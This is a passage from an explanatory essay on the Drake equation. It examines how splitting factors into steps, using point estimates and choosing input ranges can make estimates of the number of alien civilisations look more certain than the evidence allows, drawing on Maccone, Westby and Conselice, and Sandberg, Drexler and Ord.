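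The limits of each factor, $a_i$ and $b_i$, determine the centre and width of the bell curve:

$$\mu = \sum_i \frac{b_i(\ln b_i - 1) - a_i(\ln a_i - 1)}{b_i - a_i}$$

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i \left[1 - \frac{a_i b_i(\ln b_i - \ln a_i)^2}{(b_i - a_i)^2}\right]$$

The median of N is then $e^{\mu}$ and its mean is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$.

Maccone's worked example uses Sagan's form of the equation, which starts from the number of stars. The last column below shows how much each factor contributes to $\sigma^2$.

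| Factor | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Share of $\sigma^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $N_*$ | 350 billion | 1 billion | 348 to 352 billion | almost 0 |
| $f_p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 2% |
| $n_e$ | 1 | 0.58 | 0 to 2 | 52% |
| $f_l$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 2% |
| $f_i$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.37 | 22% |
| $f_c$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.37 | 22% |
| $f_L$ | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 0.83 to 1.17 in a million | 0.5% |

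The means multiply to 3,500 civilisations. The formulas give $\mu$ = 7.46 and $\sigma^2$ = 1.94, so the lognormal distribution has a median of 1,740, a mean of 4,590 and a standard deviation of 11,195. Its most likely value is about 250. Maccone also calculates a 75% chance that the nearest civilisation is between 1,361 and 3,979 light-years away.

Maccone called the rise from 3,500 to 4,590 good news for the search, but it comes entirely from the lognormal approximation. The mean of a product of independent quantities is exactly the product of their means, which here is 3,500. His own earlier numerical calculation, which did not use the central limit theorem, gave that mean and a standard deviation of 3,953. The approximation therefore overstates the mean by 31% and gives a standard deviation almost three times the calculated value.

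The error comes from the lognormal distribution's long tail. In Maccone's example, N cannot exceed about 52,000, its value when every factor is at the top of its range. The lognormal distribution has no upper limit, and although it puts only 0.7% of its probability above 52,000, those impossible values contribute about 15% of its mean. Maccone nevertheless dropped the numerical calculation because the two curves looked much the same on a graph.

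Maccone described most of the inputs as arbitrary, chosen only to show the mathematics, so it would be unfair to criticise them as estimates. But they show that the method's results depend on the input ranges. In his example, $n_e$ causes half of the spread and $f_l$ almost none, because he assumed that life begins on between a third and two-thirds of suitable planets.

When Maccone presented his method at the SETI Institute in April 2008, Drake was in the audience. Maccone apologised to him for "disrupting the beautiful simplicity of your equation".

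### Forty-nine steps

Maccone also concluded that "The Higher the Number of Factors in the Statistical Drake equation, The Better," and called this the Data Enrichment Principle. He reasoned that the central limit theorem works best for sums with many terms.

Mieli, Valli and Maccone (2023), in *Astrobiology*, applied this by splitting the equation into 49 steps, drawing on astronomy, geology, biology, palaeontology and futurology. Their calculation gave three "static" civilisations, including ours, that stay near home, and 2,000 "potentially dynamic" ones that use far more energy and could move around the galaxy. They wrote that Maccone's approach "becomes more reliable the more levels are introduced", and Maccone repeated the claim in *Mathematical Astrobiology* (2024).

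Part of their method is an improvement. They separate steps that become more likely with time, like finding the way out of a maze, from steps that become less likely, like staying on a rope bridge. If a planet has a 70% chance of surviving some constant danger for 7 billion years, its chance of surviving for half that time is √0.7, or about 84%. This lets them estimate separately how many planets last long enough for microbes and how many last long enough for intelligence.

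Mieli and colleagues start with 11 billion suitable stars and 0.18 planets per star, both based on surveys. The probabilities for the individual steps have much weaker support. They list nine dangers a planet has to survive, including nearby supernovae (exploding stars), flares from its own star and an unstable axis. They say they have "no experimental data" for long-lasting bombardment by meteors but assign it a small risk anyway. For flares, they choose a survival chance of just over 50%.

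Their figure for supernovae doesn't fit their own data, and adding 48 other steps doesn't correct it. They calculate that about one star in 1,000 has exploded over 7 billion years and that stars are about 5 light-years apart. They then give a planet a 70% chance of escaping any explosion within 40 light-years. But a sphere of that radius contains about 2,100 stars, so about two should have exploded. If explosions happen at random, the chance of none is about 12%. The 70% could still be right if planets usually survive such an explosion, but then the step needs an estimate of how often they do.

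### What the central limit theorem does not provide

The central limit theorem implies that the logarithm of N gets closer to a bell curve as the number of independent factors grows, but the curve's centre and width still come from the estimates. If $f_l$ in Maccone's example were 1,000 times too high, correcting it would lower the median from 1,740 civilisations to 1.7 and leave the shape of the distribution unchanged. Using 49 factors could make the curve smoother and still leave an error of that size.

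Even the bell-curve shape of log N is guaranteed only if, roughly speaking, the factors are independent and no single one supplies most of the variance. Maccone wrote that these conditions are "certainly fulfilled" because of the reality of the astronomy, biology and sociology involved, and did not discuss them further. But in the ranges from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, $f_l$ supplies almost all of the variance, so the distribution of log N has almost the same shape as that of log $f_l$. They get a distribution with two humps instead of a bell curve.

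Splitting $f_l$ into 50 chemical steps would not necessarily solve this problem. If all 50 depend on the same unknown, such as how readily the right molecules form in water, they will all be easy or all be hard, and the sum of their logarithms can have a distribution with the same shape as the unknown's.

### How splitting hides uncertainty

Suppose that a factor is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. Someone splits it into ten equal parts and gives each an uncertainty of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2. This seems reasonable, since ten times 0.3 is 3. But if they also treat the parts as independent, the squares of the uncertainties add, as in the previous section, and the total is

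$$\sqrt{10 \times 0.3^2} = 0.95$$

The factor now seems uncertain by only about one order of magnitude, although nobody has learned anything new about it. With 100 parts, each uncertain by 0.03 orders of magnitude, the total uncertainty would be 0.3 orders of magnitude, and with enough parts it would almost disappear.

One way to split the factor without understating its uncertainty is to make each part more uncertain. Ten independent parts each need an uncertainty of 0.95 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 9, to keep the total at 3. The other way is to allow for correlated errors. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, ten parts with an uncertainty of 0.3 each give a total of 2.2, and only a correlation of 1 restores the full 3.

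The same problem is larger with 49 steps. If each is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and all are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 17. If all the estimates are 1.5 times too high, the product is more than 400 million times too high. The real uncertainty is presumably somewhere in between, but a calculation that assumes independence gives only the factor of 17. Mieli and colleagues treat the astronomical dangers as largely independent, but some probably aren't, since crowded regions with many young, massive stars have more supernovae and more gamma-ray bursts.

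### How splitting lowers the answer

Splitting can also shift the estimate itself. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and someone divides it into ten equally likely steps that must all happen. Each step then has a 93.3% chance. If they judge each step to be 90% likely, the product is 35%. An error of about three percentage points per step, which would be hard to notice, reduces the estimate by almost a third.

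With 49 steps, each would have to be 98.6% likely for the product to be 50%. At 95% each, the product is 8%, and at 90% it is 0.6%. So if Mieli and colleagues judged every step 5% too low, their N would be about 12 times too low.

For rare events, a few moderate guesses can produce an estimate that is far too high. If life begins on one suitable planet in 10³⁰, someone who splits this into three steps and gives each what they consider a pessimistic 1% gets one in a million, which is 10²⁴ times too high. This overestimate and the underestimate from using many steps both come from a preference for moderate probabilities, so the number of steps partly determines how crowded the galaxy seems. Course notes from the University of Maryland warn students that by choosing how many factors to include, "you can get the conclusions you want while appearing reasonable and conservative throughout".

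### Six stages to a nomination

Nobody knows the true N, but we know how a similar estimate turned out. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to survive, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. According to Morris (2016), Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance the following January. Trump won the nomination that summer.

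One surprise does not prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Better evidence comes from March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method put his chance of passing the last two at 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, and recommended that nobody use this kind of reasoning.

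Yudkowsky's main criticism concerns conditional probabilities. The chance of passing stage five has to be the chance for a candidate who has already passed four, and such a candidate is probably much stronger than anyone thought at the start. Silver certainly knew this rule, but Yudkowsky argues that people who merely imagine four successes change their minds much less than people who see them happen. Someone estimating the last of 49 steps towards a civilisation has the same difficulty. They must consider a planet that has already passed the other 48, perhaps because it has an unusually calm star in a quiet part of the galaxy.

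Yudkowsky also points out that some stages may be unnecessary if the goal can be reached another way. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of his argument, adds that Trump won so many delegates that the endgame Silver had listed as a stage never took place. Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities, particularly if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. The market's 74% required something like 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other, and a single forecaster giving those numbers would have sounded rash.

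Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* calls Silver's choice of six stages arbitrary. Four stages would have given a 6% chance, and seven would have given 0.8%. In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) applied his method to all 17 candidates in the race. Each faced similar hurdles, so each should have had about a 1.6% chance. Those chances add up to only 27%, but one of the candidates was almost certain to win. This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on knowing the result.

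There is also a good case for splitting an estimate into steps. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had left out alternative routes because he thought them far less likely. He conceded that the difficulty of imagining a chain of successes is a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but argued that listing the steps makes people consider problems they would otherwise overlook. Businesses regularly use this method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and Kaufman says they do much better than by guessing the total. A commenter on one of his Facebook posts recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project,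 a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

van Gelder (2016) connects Yudkowsky's criticism to the opposite mistake, which people also allegedly make, of failing to multiply probabilities along a chain. Someone who finds ten 90% steps reassuring and expects the whole plan to succeed has made an error as large as Silver's.

Kaufman's defence is convincing for websites, where a business can count how many of its last 10,000 visitors passed each step and check the product against actual sales. The early factors in the Drake equation are somewhat similar, since astronomers can count stars and planets. The later factors have no counts, and there is no final total to check the product against, so listing the steps can help us identify what to investigate but not how likely each step is.

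### Rare Earth and plate tectonics

Many proposed new factors are conditions that Earth happens to satisfy. In *Rare Earth* (2000), the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued that microbes may be common in the universe but animals rare. Their version of the equation includes the fraction of planets with a large moon, the fraction of planetary systems with a planet like Jupiter and the fraction of planets with few mass extinctions. Mieli and colleagues use some of the same ideas, requiring a stable axis, which the Moon gives Earth, as well as a carbon cycle and a magnetic field.

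A factor for a condition such as having a large moon is right only if the condition is necessary. Suppose 1% of planets with life have a large moon, and intelligence evolves on 10% of those and 5% of the rest. The moon doubles the chance of intelligence but is not necessary for it. The correct value of $f_i$ is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0505. Treating the moon as essential gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is about 50 times too low. Planets without the helpful feature can produce most of the civilisations because there are so many more of them.

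The geologist Robert Stern and the geophysicist Taras Gerya proposed two more factors in 2024. One is the fraction of habitable planets with both continents and oceans. The other is the fraction of those that have had plate tectonics, the slow movement of large pieces of the crust, for at least 500 million years. They estimated that the product of the two has an upper limit between 0.00003 and 0.002, and used it in place of $f_i$, which had supposedly been 1 at Green Bank. With the other Green Bank values unchanged, the range for N falls from between 20 and 50,000,000 to between 0.0006 and 100,000.

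If both conditions are necessary, the product gives us an upper limit on $f_i$, because intelligence can't be more common than the planets that allow it. Further requirements could only lower that limit. There is some reason to think the conditions matter. Moving plates recycle carbon and nutrients and build mountains. Dry land is probably important for technology, since it is hard to make fire or smelt metal under water. Stern and Gerya argue that modern plate tectonics began in the billion years or so before animals spread, and helped cause that spread.

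However, this is a coincidence on one planet, and geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics began. Nobody has observed plate tectonics on a planet around another star, so estimates of how common it is there rely on models and on the Solar System, where only Earth clearly has it. The upper limit is therefore no more reliable than the claim that intelligence needs plate tectonics.

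The new factors are also easy to misuse. Stern and Gerya used them to replace an $f_i$ of 1, which didn't account for any obstacles to intelligence. Someone who already used 0.01 for $f_i$, because intelligence seemed to need many lucky conditions, may have had some of the same conditions in mind. Multiplying that 0.01 by 0.002 would then count the same obstacles twice. To avoid this, they would have to re-estimate $f_i$ for planets that already have continents, oceans and long-lasting plate tectonics, and Earth is the only such planet we know of.

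## How can the answer look more certain than its inputs?

When people multiply single values for the seven factors, they treat each value as exactly right. The product is also a single number, and it looks the same whether the factors were measured or guessed. It can make it seem practically impossible that we are alone in the galaxy, even when the uncertainty in the inputs leaves a good chance that we are.

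### A galaxy that is either full or empty

Suppose N is 1,000 times some unknown fraction, which is equally likely to be 1 or one in a million. N is then either 1,000 or 0.001, and its mean is 500. Someone who puts 500 into the formula $e^{-N}$ gets a chance of about $10^{-217}$ that the galaxy has no civilisations. But there is a 50% chance that N is 0.001, in which case the galaxy is almost certainly empty. The correct calculation averages the two chances:

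$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-1000} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-0.001} \approx 0.4995$$

So the galaxy is about as likely to be empty as not.

Choosing a different average doesn't help. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.001 is 1, but the chance of exactly one civilisation is only about one in 2,000. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* gives a simpler case. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

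Unless N is known exactly, putting its mean into $e^{-N}$ underestimates the chance that the galaxy is empty. That chance is already practically zero once N is above about 10, so a very large N in one case can't make up for a very small N in another.

### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a toy model in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to show that the same thing happens when many factors are moderately uncertain. In the model, the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star is the product of nine factors, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2.

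The obvious point estimate for each factor is 0.1. Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has N = 100, and the chance that none of those stars has a civilisation is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Anyone who believed this would need a special explanation for an empty galaxy. The three researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing all nine factors at random many times, and the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws.

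The mean of N is 100 with either method, since the factors are independent. The point estimates hide how widely N varies around that mean:

| | Point estimates | Random draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of N | 100 | 100 |
| Median of N | 100 | about 9 |
| Chance that N is below 100 | 0 | about 82% |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 0 | about 25% |
| Chance of an empty galaxy | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 21% |

N can be as high as 51,200 in this model. It exceeds 1,000 in only 2% of draws, but those draws account for almost 40% of the mean. The mean of 100 is correct, but it is a poor forecast of N, and reading it as one is a mistake. Lumina, a software company that rebuilt the researchers' calculation, calls this kind of mistake the "flaw of averages", a phrase it takes from a book by Sam Savage.

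The mean is still useful for some questions. If astronomers could examine a million random stars perfectly, either method would give them about a one in 1,000 chance of finding a civilisation, because only the average chance per star matters in such a small search. The average is not enough to work out the chance that the whole galaxy is empty, because all 100 billion stars share the same nine unknown factors. If one factor is tiny, it is tiny for every star, and the number of stars may not be enough to compensate.

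The size of the mistake depends on how uncertain the factors are. If each were between 0.09 and 0.11, N would be at least about 39, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible, as the point estimates imply. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord chose the range of 0 to 0.2 only for illustration, so the 21% is not an estimate for the Milky Way.

### The published answers

The three researchers also collected dozens of published point estimates of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. If N is 0.0003, the chance that the galaxy has no other civilisations is 99.97%. If N is 100 million, that chance is a decimal that starts with more than 43 million zeros. Whatever the true N is, at least one of these two estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 500,000.

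Of the published estimates, 64% are above 100. Anyone who took one of those at face value would have to be at least as sure that we are not alone as the point estimates in the toy model suggest. Readers who see only one estimate can't tell how much the others disagree. Even the full spread probably understates the uncertainty, since the researchers think authors have been overconfident and the range should be substantially wider.

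### Thirty-six civilisations

One of the best-known recent estimates comes from Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*. They concluded that, under their strictest assumptions, the galaxy should have at least 36 civilisations able to communicate. Instead of the usual seven factors, they multiplied these quantities:

| Quantity | Value | Range |
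| --- | --- | --- |
| stars in the galaxy | 250 billion | 100 to 400 billion |
| fraction that are 4.5 to 5.5 billion years old | 0.015 | 0.012 to 0.018 |
| rocky planets in the habitable zone per star | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| fraction of stars with at least the Sun's share of heavy elements | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| fraction of the available time with a civilisation | 100 years in 1 billion | none given |

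The first four rows multiply to about 355 million suitable planets. Westby and Conselice assume that every such planet produces a civilisation while it is between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old, and that each civilisation lasts 100 years. One planet in 10 million would then have a civilisation at any given time, which gives about 36 civilisations. In Drake's terms, they set $f_l$, $f_i$ and $f_c$ to 1 and L to 100 years. They justify this by assuming that Earth is typical.

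The estimate of 36 has error bars of +175 and −32. Multiplying the highest values of the four astronomical factors gives the upper limit of 211, and multiplying the lowest gives the lower limit of 4. This is a cautious way to combine errors, because it assumes that all four are off in the same direction. If the errors were independent, adding their squares would give a range of roughly 11 to 95. But the range of 4 to 211 does not account for uncertainty about life, intelligence, technology or L.

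The table below keeps Westby and Conselice's astronomical values and changes only the other assumptions. Each row uses a different value for the share of suitable planets that ever produce a civilisation.

| Share of suitable planets | L = 100 years | L = 10,000 years | L = 1 million years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 36 | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| one in 1,000 | 0.036 | 3.6 | 360 |
| one in a million | 0.000036 | 0.0036 | 0.36 |

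Only one of these nine values falls between 4 and 211, the one Westby and Conselice chose.

The error bars don't fully cover the astronomy either. The figure of 0.015 comes from assuming that the Milky Way formed its stars on the same schedule as the universe as a whole, with a peak about 10 billion years ago. Prantzos thinks our galaxy has formed stars at a roughly constant pace. If it had done so for exactly 10 billion years, 10% of its stars would be the right age and the answer would be about 240, above the top of the range. Westby and Conselice point out that red dwarfs, which host most of the planets in their estimate, may not be stable enough for life. Leaving them out would reduce the estimate from 36 to about 10.

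Westby and Conselice call their estimate of 36 civilisations a lower limit because ours has already sent out radio signals for about 100 years, but the average civilisation might do so for less time. They also write that their results are upper limits on the number of planets that form intelligent life, since they assume that every suitable planet does so. So 36 is not a limit on N in either direction, because it is too low if civilisations last longer and too high if life is rare.

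The fixed values also influence what Westby and Conselice conclude from the absence of signals. After holding the biological factors constant, they call the lifetime of civilisations "by far the most important factor" in their equation, much as Sagan did in *Cosmos*. Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence* therefore presents the silence as bad news for our future. If life is certain to appear, short lifetimes are an obvious explanation for the silence. But Westby and Conselice also mention that intelligent life may not automatically form on suitable planets, in which case we may learn nothing from the silence about how long civilisations last.

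### A floor mistaken for a ceiling

A mistake in the calculation can make the answer look more certain than its inputs. In *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, the physicist Orfeu Bertolami rewrites part of the equation as five conditional probabilities. He puts each between 0.1 and 1 because he thinks each step follows naturally from the one before, and he concludes that their product is at most about 10⁻⁴. But five factors in that range can have a product anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 1.

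If each of the five probabilities is at least 0.1, their product is at least 10⁻⁵, not at most 10⁻⁵. The product can be close to 1, and if all five were 0.9, it would be 0.59.

He then uses 10⁻⁴ as if it were the actual value. With guesses for the remaining quantities, he gets 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ for everything except L, and he puts the uncertainty at one or two orders of magnitude. But even if all his other guesses are right, his own limits for the five probabilities allow anything from 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.5 × 10⁻³, a range of five orders of magnitude. Those guesses are weak too. For the share of civilisations that develop technology, he settles on one in 10,000, which lies between an estimate of one in 1,000 based on human societies and one in 10 million based on the number of species on Earth. His formula also divides by the fraction of stars with planets, so a higher fraction would mean fewer civilisations.

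Bertolami concludes that a civilisation would have to search for at least 22 years to succeed. He sets 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ times the search time equal to 1, which makes the search time about 71 million. To get 22 years, he must have counted in seconds, since 71 million seconds is about 2.3 years, and multiplied by ten to allow for ten radio frequencies. Counting in years would give about 710 million years instead. The formula doesn't show which unit is right, because he has replaced the star formation rate, which is measured per year, with the fraction of stars that resemble the Sun, which has no unit. He admits that the subject has "clearly shaky grounds" and that reliable estimates are "somewhat hopeless".

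### Where the impression of certainty comes from

Measured factors make the guesses multiplied with them look more credible. Westby and Conselice divide the galaxy into 28 regions to work out how many stars have enough heavy elements. For the region around the Sun, they give the fraction as 0.5030, with an error of 0.0025. They also assume, with no error bar, that intelligence always evolves on a suitable planet. The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf, in Nautilus' *The Trouble with Counting Alien Civilizations* (2020), calls such assumptions the weak link in almost every paper on the subject. More careful work on the stars would not make those assumptions any stronger.

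Extra digits also make the answer look more certain. According to Vatican Observatory's *How many Manhattans are there in the universe?* (2020), astronomers scorned the exact figure of 36 because, given the uncertainties, nobody could believe so specific a number. The Christian Science Monitor's *How many civilizations are in our galaxy?* opened its report on an earlier study by Duncan Forgan of the University of Edinburgh with "The answer is 361."

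Precise figures can also carry over from one calculation into the next. Westby and Conselice work out how long civilisations must last for neighbours to talk. The longer civilisations last, the more of them exist at once and the closer the nearest one is. In their strictest scenario, the distance to the nearest civilisation in light-years equals the lifetime in years at 3,060, so a message and its reply would take 6,120 years. The error bars on that figure run from 3,380 to 12,680 years and again cover only the astronomical uncertainty. Pocket's *Scientists say most likely number of contactable alien civilisations is 36* reported that our civilisation would need to survive "at least another 6,120 years", without the error bars.

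The mathematical form also makes an opinion look like a result. People who read that "civilisations are probably quite common" are likely to ask why, whereas N = 36 looks like a scientific finding. The blog post *Intelligent Life in the Galaxy* (2020) accepts that the equation is correct but argues that the numbers for life are wild guesses. Both points are right, but readers can easily trust the answer because they trust the multiplication. Jill Tarter has called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", which is a good description as long as nobody mistakes the organised guesses for knowledge.

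Headlines then drop any remaining conditions. The journalist Mellor (2020) began his article with "We are not alone" and gave the number of alien races as 36. CBS News' *There may be more than 36 intelligent alien civilizations* explains the assumptions only in the body of the article, which also gives 36 as a minimum but later reports a range that starts at four. Pocket's headline gives 36 as the "most likely number", which is true only if every suitable planet produces a civilisation that lasts a century. Journalists were not entirely to blame, since Conselice told one of them that "for the first time we really have an estimate" of the number of active civilisations.

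### What the authors say in their defence

Westby and Conselice describe the Drake equation as fundamentally unsolvable until someone finds extraterrestrial life. They therefore present their results as nine scenarios for the number of civilisations, which differ in when intelligence can appear and what share of heavy elements its star needs. With L always set at 100 years, the results run from 36 to 928. The highest results from assuming that civilisations can appear at any time after a star is 5 billion years old, and that the star needs only a tenth of the Sun's share of heavy elements.

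Conselice defended the approach in a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 008*. He said the paper offers a benchmark under a few assumptions and doesn't settle how many civilisations there are, and he admitted that the main assumption could be wrong. He justified it by saying that stars form predictably wherever the conditions are right, so perhaps life does too. Scharf criticises the assumptions but credits the study for being open about them. The Vatican Observatory column adds that a model is useful because it makes people state their assumptions and see which ones matter.

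This is a good defence of the paper as a conditional calculation. "If every suitable planet produces a civilisation that lasts 100 years, there are about 36" is a reasonable claim, and people can argue separately about whether the condition holds. The defence is much weaker for "there should be at least 36", because the calculation doesn't estimate how likely the condition is. The comparison with stars doesn't provide an estimate either. Astronomers have watched stars form in many places and know what conditions they need, but nobody has comparable observations or knowledge of how life begins.

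Turning the scenario into a forecast requires judging how likely the condition is to be true. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance and thinks that otherwise civilisations almost never arise. The mean of N is then 3.6, but the chance that the galaxy is empty is about 90%. Someone who makes the same assumption but gives the condition a 90% chance gets a mean of about 32 and a 10% chance of an empty galaxy. Both people can accept every astronomical figure in the paper, and the error bars of 4 to 211 don't help to choose between them.

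## What changes when each factor is given a range instead of one value?

With a range for each factor, the equation gives a range of possible values for N, and there can be a large chance that N is below 1. In the main calculation of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the mean of N is 27 million, but there is a 52% chance that N is below 1, in which case we are probably alone in the galaxy. The 52% depends mainly on the judgement that life is about as likely to begin easily on a suitable planet as to begin only rarely.

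### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch with friends at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had been looking at a cartoon of aliens leaving a flying saucer, and Fermi, as Lumina retells the story, asked "Where is everybody?" The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation of many civilisations in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars and the fact that nobody has found any.

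The lack of radio signals is weak evidence against other civilisations on its own, because astronomers have examined so few stars. Jill Tarter has compared the searches so far to dipping one drinking glass into the ocean to look for fish. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 made a stronger argument. They argued that even slow expansion would fill the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so one old civilisation that travelled between stars should have reached us long ago.

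People have proposed many explanations, including that interstellar travel is impossible, that aliens visit discreetly, and that civilisations destroy themselves first. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the path from lifeless matter to a galaxy-wide civilisation must include at least one step that almost nobody passes, which he called the Great Filter. As *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) explains, the step could be behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins. It could also lie ahead, in which case our prospects are poor. Hanson concluded that finding extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, since it would make an early filter less likely.

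All of this depends on being confident that N is large. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that this confidence is unjustified, and they tested that claim in two ways.

### Recombining published estimates

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first collects the values that other writers had published for each factor and draws from them at random in a Monte Carlo simulation. A single draw might combine an optimist's $L$ with a pessimist's $f_l$, which breaks up each writer's tendency to choose high or low values throughout.

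The mean of N was 53 million and the median was 100. N was below 1 in 30% of draws and below $10^{-10}$ in 10%. The observable universe, the part whose light has had time to reach us, holds more than ten billion times as many stars as the Milky Way. If N is below $10^{-10}$ for one galaxy, we are probably alone in the whole observable universe.

These percentages describe opinions. The three researchers think the published values are too optimistic and too close together, so they offer the 30% as a cautious figure. They use it to show that even people who trust the literature should not be surprised by an empty galaxy. One critic traced six of the lowest published values for $f_l$ and $f_i$ and concluded that the researchers had misreported four of them. One of these, 0.00001, goes back to Sagan's 1963 paper. Sagan had used it for the share of all stars with a civilisation, and his value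 for $f_i$ was 0.1.

The researchers reply that the general picture holds without the most pessimistic estimates. That is plausible for the 30% figure, but I doubt it for the 10% figure. The median N is 100, and a draw counts toward the 10% only if it is at least 12 orders of magnitude lower, which is hard to reach without at least one extreme value.

### The researchers' own ranges

The second calculation replaces the published values with ranges meant to reflect current scientific knowledge. Six of the seven factors have a log-uniform distribution, which gives each order of magnitude in the range the same probability. For example, L is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 years as between one billion and ten billion.

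| Factor | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R_*$ | 1 to 100 stars a year | 10 |
| $f_p$ | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
| $n_e$ | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
| $f_l$ | from almost 0 to 1 (see below) | about 0.6 |
| $f_i$ | 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 |
| $f_c$ | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | 1 million |

Some of these ranges are only illustrative. Astronomers know the star formation rate to within a much narrower range than the one in the table. The researchers think the uncertainty about intelligence could be as large as that about life, but they kept the range for $f_i$ narrow for simplicity.

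"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" calculates $f_l$, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, from $\lambda V t$, the average number of times life would start on such a planet. It gives $\lambda V t$ a lognormal distribution with a median of about one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation of the median runs from $10^{-50}$ to $10^{50}$ starts per planet. In about half of the random draws from this distribution, life begins on nearly every suitable planet, and in nearly all the others it begins on almost none.

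| | Published estimates | Researchers' own ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that N is below $10^{-10}$ | 10% | 38% |

The mean of N is about 80 million times its median, partly because of L and partly because of $f_l$. L has a median of a million years but a mean of about 540 million, which is the main reason the means of the six factors other than $f_l$ multiply to about 55 million while their medians multiply to only about 3,000. Since $f_l$ is close to 1 about half the time and close to 0 otherwise, including it only halves the mean, to 27 million. But it lowers the median about 10,000-fold, to 0.32, because nearly half of the draws now have almost no life.

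"N is below 1" does not mean exactly the same thing as "we are alone". If N is 0.5, there is still a 39% chance of at least one other civilisation, and if N is 2, there is a 14% chance of none. But only about 4% of the draws fall in each order of magnitude near 1, so the distinction changes the 52% by about one percentage point.

### Checking the result by hand

The chance that we are alone in the observable universe is the easiest to check. The medians of the other six factors multiply to 10 × 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 3,000, which is $10^{3.5}$. For N to fall below $10^{-10}$, $f_l$ must therefore be below $10^{-13.5}$. A rate of $10^{-13.5}$ starts per planet is 13.5 orders of magnitude below the median, or 0.27 standard deviations, since the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. A bell curve has 39% of its area below that point, close to the 38% in the paper.

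For the galaxy, N can fall below 1 in two ways:

- Life begins easily, but the other factors are small. The other six factors multiply to less than 1 in about 10% of draws. Since life begins easily in half of all draws, this adds 5 percentage points.
- Life is rare enough to outweigh the other factors. This takes a rate below about $10^{-3.5}$, which is 0.07 standard deviations under the median, and the chance is 47%.

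The total is 52%, as in the paper.

Two groups who rebuilt the model got slightly different answers from the original. Lumina found 48% for the galaxy and could not work out why, even after examining the researchers' code. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, by Baak and Snoek, reports 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the universe. The difference is probably because both groups read the 50 as a standard deviation in natural logarithms, where one unit is a factor of 2.718 and 50 units are only about 22 orders of magnitude. With a spread of 22 orders of magnitude, the hand calculation gives 48% and 27%.

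The same method works for a much smaller spread, though the paper does not report that case. Suppose someone thinks the typical error in the life rate is five orders of magnitude. They would be about 95% sure that the average number of starts per planet is between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{10}$, which is still a very wide range. The spread of the other six factors, about 2.6 orders of magnitude, now matters too. The squares of the two spreads add, so the combined spread is √(5² + 2.6²), or 5.6. The universe is empty only if N falls 13.5 orders of magnitude below $10^{3.5}$, which is now 2.4 standard deviations away.

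| Spread of the life rate | Chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy | Chance that N is below $10^{-10}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 orders of magnitude | 52% | 39% |
| 22 orders of magnitude | 48% | 27% |
| 5 orders of magnitude | about 30% | about 1% |
| none, with $f_l$ = 1 | 10% | 0% |

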